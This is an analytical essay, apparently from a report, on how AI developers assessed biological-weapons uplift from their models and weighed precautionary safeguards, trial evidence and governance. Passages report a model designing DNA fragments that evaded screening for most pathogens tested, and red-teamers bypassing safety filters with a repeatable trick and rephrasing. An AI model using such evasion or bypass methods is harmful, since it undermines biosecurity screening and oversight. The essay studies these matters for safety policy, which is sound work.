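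Pooling the results from all five tasks gives more precise estimates. By these estimates, there is about an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task, and it most likely multiplies the success rate by roughly 1.4. Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis.

People with AI also got further before they failed. They succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead can raise the completion rate on many later steps.

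How much the models helped depended on the task. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA assembly task the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner but ordered the right ones about as often as the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have got them better advice. Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, so asking more questions probably would not have helped.

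The trial also somewhat weakened the sceptics' case, because manual skill seems to be a lower barrier in some parts of the work than many people had assumed, with or without AI. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people normally learn from a teacher. More than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Anthropic's small pilot in 2024 had suggested the same thing.

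For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out: 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. In a trial of this size, that means about 9 and 21 successes. The actual numbers were 5 and 4. The forecasters slightly overestimated the novices' ability and greatly overestimated how much the models would help. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

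### What the trial implies about the 2025 models

Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times for acceptable uplift is a rough basis for comparison, since the company had originally meant it for trials under real-world conditions. The upper end of the interval for the main outcome is 2.62, so by this measure the mid-2025 models gave novices less help than the limit allowed.

The comparison is rough, because the limit concerned weapons and the laboratory tasks were harmless stand-ins. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. They could also use several companies' models at once, so there is no separate figure for Opus 4 or GPT-5. Small gains might also build up over a long project. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the combined gain would be 1.42³, or about 2.9 times. There was no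 sign of this in the trial, where the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, but a real attempt would involve more than three stages.

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. A determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better, or add specialised tools. The trial gives good reason to think the 2025 models were further from the threshold than their scores on written tests suggested, but it was too small and too short to prove that they were below it.

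*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another study of novices, cannot fill this gap because it covers work done entirely on a computer, with models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds took on programming tasks. The benchmarks included the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, so the study can show whether novices get good answers from a model, but not whether they could then act on those answers in a laboratory, which is the point the sceptics had insisted on.

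Sentinel Bio and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, funded the laboratory trial. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which benefit from a reassuring result. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original level, but they did so before learning who was in which group, and the change made the task easier for both groups.

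### Why the answer came too late

The paper by Hong and colleagues is dated 18 February 2026. By then o3 had been out for ten months, Opus 4 for nearly nine and GPT-5 for six, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. METR counted four frontier model launches during the trial itself.

The delay had more to do with people's time than with money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year. METR's author proposed running such trials about every six months to check the quick tests that developers use at each release. Later trials should be faster to set up, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. The proposal works only if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models such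 as gpt-oss.

Anthropic made the same complaint in February 2026. It wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", that the results remained ambiguous, and that stronger models are available by the time such studies end. It did not name the trial. The description fits Active Site's, which had published its results six days earlier, and Anthropic has a seat on the board of one of that trial's funders. But Anthropic may have meant a different trial.

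### Google's verdict and its new definition

Google did conclude that Deep Think had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It then rewrote the definition of that CCL, and in November it found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the lower alert threshold.

| | Framework of February 2025 | Framework of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
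| Who receives the help | People with few resources | People with low to medium resources |
| What the help must do | Substantially raise their ability to cause a mass casualty event | Lead to additional expected harm at severe scale in chosen reference scenarios |
| Model assessed at release | Deep Think (August) | Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| Verdict at release | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided | Alert threshold not reached |

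The first change makes the level easier to reach, because a model now counts as dangerous if it helps a better-equipped group. The effect of the second change, which requires experts to estimate the extra harm, is harder to predict. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.24% to 0.97%. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people and one novice makes a serious attempt each decade, the model adds about 73 expected deaths per decade. With 20 attempts, it adds about 1,460. Whether a model reaches the level therefore depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, which no test of the model can measure.

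The conclusion about Deep Think is probably based a good deal on evidence, since the outside testers had only interim results at launch, but outsiders know little about the reasoning behind it.

The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is more puzzling, since a newer and generally stronger model was rated lower than Deep Think. Google's further work may have shown that the August alert was too cautious. Google sets the alert in relation to the CCL, so the new definition may also have moved it. A less likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro had less knowledge of dangerous biology. Google could separate these explanations by judging Deep Think under the new definition and Gemini 3 Pro under the old one, and explaining its reasons. It has not published such a comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from the new definition.

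### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained why it had given up on parts of the old one. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

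The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

Ambiguity about whether the thresholds had been crossed only partly explains why Anthropic loosened its commitments. It does help explain why the thresholds failed to convince anyone else, since a regulator is unlikely to act just because a company cannot rule something out. But Anthropic's own rule, to apply the safeguards when in doubt, had worked, and by its own account the burden was reasonable. Its stronger reason for loosening the commitments was that it might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. It cited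 RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". It also blamed a political climate that had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic now uses two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 closely follows the threshold that prompted the ASL-3 protections in 2025, which was significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. But it covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The higher threshold in 2025 was substantial help to a state's weapons programme. Like Google, Anthropic changed its thresholds before it was known whether its models had crossed the earlier ones.

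### Claude Opus 5 and the lower threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities, but still did not claim to know that the model had them. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. It reasoned that Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models such as Sonnet 4.6, which it had already treated as CB-1 as a precaution.

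On the two long virology tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, where Opus 4 had scored 0.83 and 0.72. By July 2026 Anthropic described its old rule-in line of 0.80 as a benchmark of "notable capability", and Opus 5 was still a borderline case after crossing it on both tasks. If no score on these tasks can rule a model in, they are no longer rule-in evaluations, though Anthropic may have been right to trust them less, especially after the laboratory trial.

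On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 scored 0.59, far above the expert average. In the DNA screening test, it designed workable fragments that evaded at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic would have recorded a low level of concern if the model had done so for all 10. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants because it judged Opus 5 no more capable in this area than Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model.

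The question may stay open because, according to the same system card, Anthropic considers it "less consequential" to determine exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold when the necessary protections are already running. It may also discuss the matter in less detail. This is a sensible way to spend limited time on a single release, but it means that activating safeguards removes much of the pressure to find out whether they were needed. Fourteen months after calling its protections for Opus 4 provisional, Anthropic was extending them to new models by comparing those models with older ones.

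Anthropic has assessed the risk differently for different models. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was unsure how far this held. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic justified its strict filters on Claude Fable 5 by saying that the model could give a would-be maker of biological weapons "significant uplift". Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offers to everyone, with stronger safeguards.

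That sounds as if the model had crossed CB-1, but Anthropic repeated in September that it could not say with full confidence that even the stronger Mythos 5.1 had done so. The two statements are compatible if the uplift goes mainly to people who already have skills and resources. Anthropic had written in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors", who are not the people CB-1 covers. The laboratory trial fits this reading, since Hong and colleagues suspected that novices, unlike experts, could not tell when a model was wrong.

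### The same doubt at the higher threshold

By mid-2026 the hardest decisions concerned the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, after extensive tests with people, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

In those tests, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time). Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

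A second exercise came closer to the definition of CB-2. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

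Results from five teams show little about averages, but they do suggest that the model can make up for much of a specialist's knowledge, which is most of what CB-2 describes. Anthropic put more weight on the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, tended to propose the same design whatever the prompt, and gave optimistic plans until challenged. It made errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to question it caught more of these mistakes than others did.

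Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. It still applied expanded safeguards that restrict access to dual-use biological research, as it had with Mythos 5, because of the model's advanced abilities. With Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic had added protections without determining whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

Anthropic's evidence for ranking its models can be thin. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests, and Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment to judge it less dangerous. Anthropic gave the models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first try and none on its second, when it got stuck checking its own work. The experiment revealed a weakness that the short automated tests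 had missed, but it consisted of only three runs, and a later version or better instructions might remove the weakness.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. The system card results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show a further modest gain. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

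Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews such documents, agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not said what higher number would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint about OpenAI in 2025. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

### Has any developer withdrawn its safeguards?

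None of the three companies has announced that it withdrew its biological safeguards after deciding that a model was less dangerous than feared. Google had the clearest opportunity, because Deep Think was below the CCL and Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, but it kept its mitigations on. OpenAI still had safeguards on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Each company releases more capable models every few months, so learning that an old model hadn't crossed a threshold gives it little reason to remove protections from a new one.

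Anthropic has loosened its filters, but it did so to reduce false alarms. At launch, Fable 5's filters sent almost every biology question, including everyday health questions, to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology questions diverted fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Constantin described the change as "a rewrite, not a removal", since the filters still block dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

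The 85% fall means that the new version lets through about 85 of every 100 questions the first version diverted, which shows how broad the first version was. The figure does not show whether the new filters catch as many dangerous questions as the old ones, which is what matters for safety. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still described strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, to organisations that apply to use it for beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity.

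Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that the company's filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations with Claude between May 2025 and April 2026. This was the largest known gap in Anthropic's protections, and it did not result from a finding about whether the thresholds had been crossed. Anthropic had not withdrawn the filters from these conversations, because they had never covered them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the gap more serious than the findings on misalignment that had drawn most of the coverage. The gap opened in the month that Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, so for eleven months the precaution was less complete than the public had reason to believe.

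## Is "we cannot rule it out" a sound reason to act?

"We cannot rule it out" is a good reason to switch on safeguards when the possible harm far outweighs their drawbacks, the developer cannot settle the doubt before release, and the safeguards exist and work. It is not enough by itself, because no set of tests rules out every danger and a developer could truthfully say the same of almost any capable model. The filters and monitors of 2025 probably met these conditions for biological weapons, but the evidence that they worked was weaker than the evidence for the other conditions.

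### The argument as an inequality

A developer should switch on safeguards when

p × H × s > C

- p is the chance that the model is over the capability threshold.
- H is the harm to expect if a model over the threshold goes out unprotected.
- s is the share of that harm that the safeguards would avert.
- C is the cost of the safeguards, including the harmless work they block.

H, the expected harm from releasing a model over the threshold without safeguards, is much smaller than the damage from a successful attack, because even most dangerous models would never lead to one. Suppose an attack would cost $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and that an unprotected model over the threshold would raise the chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000 during its time on the market. H is then $200 million. If there is a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold, and safeguards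 would prevent half the harm, the expected saving is 0.2 × $200 million × 0.5 = $20 million, so safeguards that cost $10 million are worth having.

The same inequality gives a break-even probability of C ÷ (H × s), which is 10% in this example. A developer has ruled out the danger well enough once p is below 10%, so "we cannot rule it out" is useful shorthand only if it means p is still above that figure. None of the three companies published a probability for its 2025 models, so outsiders could not check whether p was above break-even.

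A developer that follows the rule will often activate safeguards it did not need. If it acts on ten models that each have a 20% chance of being over the threshold, about eight will be below it, but all ten decisions will still have been right.

### When the inequality fails

All the figures in this table are invented to show how the result changes.

| Case | p | H | s | Expected saving | C | Act? |
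|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, as above | 20% | $200 million | 50% | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Filters that most attackers can get past | 20% | $200 million | 10% | $4 million | $10 million | No |
| Withholding the model | 20% | $200 million | 100% | $40 million | $500 million | No |
| Filters, with good evidence that the model is harmless | 2% | $200 million | 50% | $2 million | $10 million | No |
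| The same, but an attack could cost $10 trillion | 2% | $10 billion | 50% | $100 million | $10 million | Yes |

People who agree about a model's abilities can therefore still disagree about safeguards because they have different attacks in mind. The last row also shows how the argument can go wrong, since a large enough imagined harm would justify almost any precaution against almost any model. A developer therefore needs evidence for H as well as for p.

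Withholding the model isn't justified here because it costs so much more than filters. But if the developer became certain that the model was over the threshold, and H were $10 billion, withholding it would avert $5 billion more harm than filters would, for an extra $490 million. The reasoning that supports cheap filters when the developer is unsure can therefore support much stronger measures when it is certain.

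The company bears most of C, while most of H falls on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would act too rarely. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues for seeking the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy and was giving his own views. He worries that burdensome measures with small benefits take safety staff away from more important work and turn people against safety rules in general. His approach is a good way to decide which safeguards to adopt first, but it does not show how many are enough, because that depends on the harm to everyone else.

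Whether filters are worth their cost also depends on what other companies do. If filters stop half of the harm, but 60% of the people they stop switch to an equally capable model without filters, the share of harm averted falls from 50% to 20%. The expected saving falls to $8 million, so filters costing $10 million are no longer worth it. All three developers allow for this. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a model with High capability and no comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic reserved a similar right in its 2025 policy, and Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

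That reasoning is correct for one company at one moment, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because a company can keep that promise while weakening its own safeguards.

### How well the premises held in 2025

Anthropic based its case that the harm would be large on both the size of an attack and the number of people able to carry one out. It argued in its policy that a model over the CBRN threshold could greatly increase that number, with "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". For cyberattacks, by contrast, Google DeepMind expected that defences might improve along with the models, and gave this as a reason against stricter security that would slow innovation. The case for burdensome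 precautions is therefore weaker for cyber than for biology, even when the test results are equally unclear.

Some people also think that the biological risk was overstated. Sceptics who stress laboratory skill in effect argue that H is small, since good advice would rarely lead to a working weapon. Karnofsky, who supports keeping the protections, wrote in February 2026 that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high. More than nine months after activating the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. This weakens the case for very expensive measures much more than the case for filters, which can be worth their cost at a fairly low probability.

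The doubt was also hard to settle in time. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing and a decision, ideally within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The practical work alone in the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. But a developer could start such a trial earlier, on a previous model. In the original example, the inequality suggests that a study that settled the question before release would be worth up to $8 million, because the developer could skip $10 million of safeguards 80% of the time. The novice trial cost $1.9 million. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a much weaker excuse after a company has had a year to pay for better evidence than it is the first time the company uses it.

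The share of harm that the safeguards avert is the hardest number to defend. Soon after Claude Opus 4 came out, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI reported that his team got past the input filter with a simple, repeatable trick and could usually rephrase any question the output filter blocked. The test took six hours, whereas successful testers had averaged 50 hours against Anthropic's earlier system. A commenter on Karnofsky's post thought that about 10 hours of work would defeat the protections on basically any model, which would barely inconvenience someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, but admitted having thought about it for only about five hours.

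These estimates describe skilled testers, and many attackers would be less skilled, give up sooner or get caught by later monitoring. If filters stopped half of all attackers, s would be 50% even though an expert could get through in a day. But nobody has measured what share of them the filters would stop. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without the policy, but he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort. Many teams had to build the filters into products, deal with customers' complaints, judge requests for exemptions and make sure that partners ran the same filters.

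### What outside observers made of it

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran approved of OpenAI treating the model as High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers copy the decision. Teran was more reserved about the safeguards themselves, leaving open how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller access, and how fast it would catch someone misusing the model. Teran therefore endorsed acting under doubt, but the third premise still has to be shown.

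When Opus 4 came out, Mowshowitz argued more bluntly for precaution. He wrote that developers should focus on which dangers they can rule out rather than which they can confirm, and that any sensible risk manager treats an unknown danger as a danger until shown otherwise. Taken literally, this goes too far because it ignores the burden of precautions, and a developer that applied it to every unknown would release nothing. It was reasonable for Opus 4 because Mowshowitz also expected the burden to be small, guessing that the filters would need about 1% more computing power and would rarely affect ordinary users.

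He also thought Anthropic would probably conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 and would lower its protections. He argued that this would mean the system was working as designed, because a developer that never has to scale back excessive security is using too little. The inequality supports his argument, since a developer that acts on modest probabilities should expect many false alarms. But Anthropic never announced that it had lowered Opus 4's protections.

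### When every model sets off the alarm

Once models do well on all the rule-out tests, the rule produces the same result for every new model, much as Google's cyber alert did for four models.

This seriously weakens the rule as a source of information, but less so as a source of protection. A company that could not rule out the risk from Opus 4 has little reason to remove the filters from a stronger successor merely because the test no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic has largely accepted this. In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, it plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that reach the lower weapons threshold.

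A permanent precaution is acceptable if its drawbacks stay small, but the company should then keep weighing them against the benefits, as it would for any other safety measure, and stop presenting each activation as a response to new evidence. The company also needs a test that can still distinguish dangerous models from safe ones at the next threshold. The response there may be a pause in development, and a company that could never rule out danger would have to either pause indefinitely or ignore its own rule.

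### What "precautionary" allows a company to leave unsaid

A company that activates safeguards as a precaution does not have to announce that its model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, so promises that depend on that finding may not apply. Google's 2025 framework said that the company would aim to inform the authorities if it assessed that a model had reached a critical capability level (CCL) and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. If Google could not tell whether a model had reached the CCL, that condition would not be met. OpenAI promised to publish information about its safeguards for models beyond the High threshold. It did so for ChatGPT agent, although on a strict reading it could have argued that the promise did not apply because it had not found that the model crossed the threshold.

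Anthropic's 2025 policy handled this better. The company promised to notify the US government whenever a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, and a model required them as soon as Anthropic failed to show that it was safely below the threshold. The promise therefore applied even while the company was undecided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The duties should be tied to the activation of safeguards, as Anthropic's notice was, and the company should be asked how likely it thinks it is that the model has crossed the threshold. Forcing companies to declare that a model has crossed it would be a poor remedy, because "precautionary" accurately described the evidence in 2025, and a company that had to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" would have good commercial reasons to choose "safe".

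### Who signs off

In each company, the people who judge the evidence work for the company or sit on its board. The rules in force for the 2025 releases were these:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the advice | Staff write a report on the model's capabilities and collect comments on it | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms | Internal experts, with outside ones where needed |
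| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates | One or more internal councils, which approve the response plan |
| Who can check the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see it before release, but the policy does not require their approval | The board's safety committee can review it, and the board can reverse it | The framework names no separate body for individual decisions |

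Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an external body that it consults on changes to its policy. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the company's framework. Google's councils are the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust and Compliance Council. By April 2026, Google's framework identified whoever accepts the remaining risk only as "the appropriate governance function", so the public now knows less about who decides.

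Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the newsletter Transformer's remark that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". The best answer to this concern is that a precautionary rule takes away some of a company's freedom. Anthropic's staff, for example, had to argue in writing that a model could stay at ASL-2, though Anthropic itself decided whether the argument was good enough. The company also promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

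The three companies' policies gave no outsider the power to overrule a decision not to activate safeguards. In 2025 all three used this freedom to be more careful, so the lack of an outside check did no visible harm. Anthropic has since moved slightly towards outside scrutiny. Since April 2026 it has let the Trust request an external review of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Its July policy goes further in principle, recommending that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until that happens, outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish.

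### Can a doubtful finding persuade anyone else?

Anthropic admitted that in the "zone of ambiguity", its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action with governments and other companies. Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to expect models to cross a single line early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to convince the world. He expects the ambiguity to last a long time, and fears that a company that stopped development alone during that period would appear to be raising a false alarm.

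His point applies much more to pausing than to filters. A company can protect its own model without persuading anyone else, and it loses little credibility if the danger turns out to be small. Precautions can also influence others without proving that a danger exists. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and reports that some companies have since added filters like its own. California, New York and the European Union have begun requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

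Those laws mostly require companies to explain what they do. Karnofsky saw no regulation close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. But he found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a measure is practical, and that it is much easier to require something developers already do. If he is right, the 2025 activations may have influenced policy more by showing that the filters were affordable than by warning about biological risks.

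### Safeguards that become necessary once they are ready

A company might find a model worrying only when it already has the safeguards to release it. OpenAI's treatment of o3 and ChatGPT agent is consistent with this but does not prove it. A developer may reasonably act at a lower p once its filters are ready, because C is then only the cost of running them. If the filters do not exist yet, C also includes the cost of delaying the launch. But readiness should not affect the developer's estimate of p, because a lack of safeguards does not make a model less dangerous.

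Karnofsky gives an insider's account of how the difficulty of adding safeguards can influence the judgment of whether they are needed. Crossing Anthropic's higher thresholds would have required protections that he did not think the company could build in time without pausing development, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But the incentive was strongest where a mistake would do the most harm. It had been much weaker in May 2025, when Anthropic had its filters ready before it finished assessing Opus 4.

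Companies can partly address this by starting to build safeguards before the risk assessment is settled, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did for biology, and by publishing in advance which results would count as worrying. That works only for safeguards a company can build. For the rest, Anthropic chose in 2026 to drop its implied promise to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk assessment easier, since staff no longer have to avoid a conclusion that would stop the company's work. The change also allows Anthropic to publish an alarming assessment and continue, provided it explains why.
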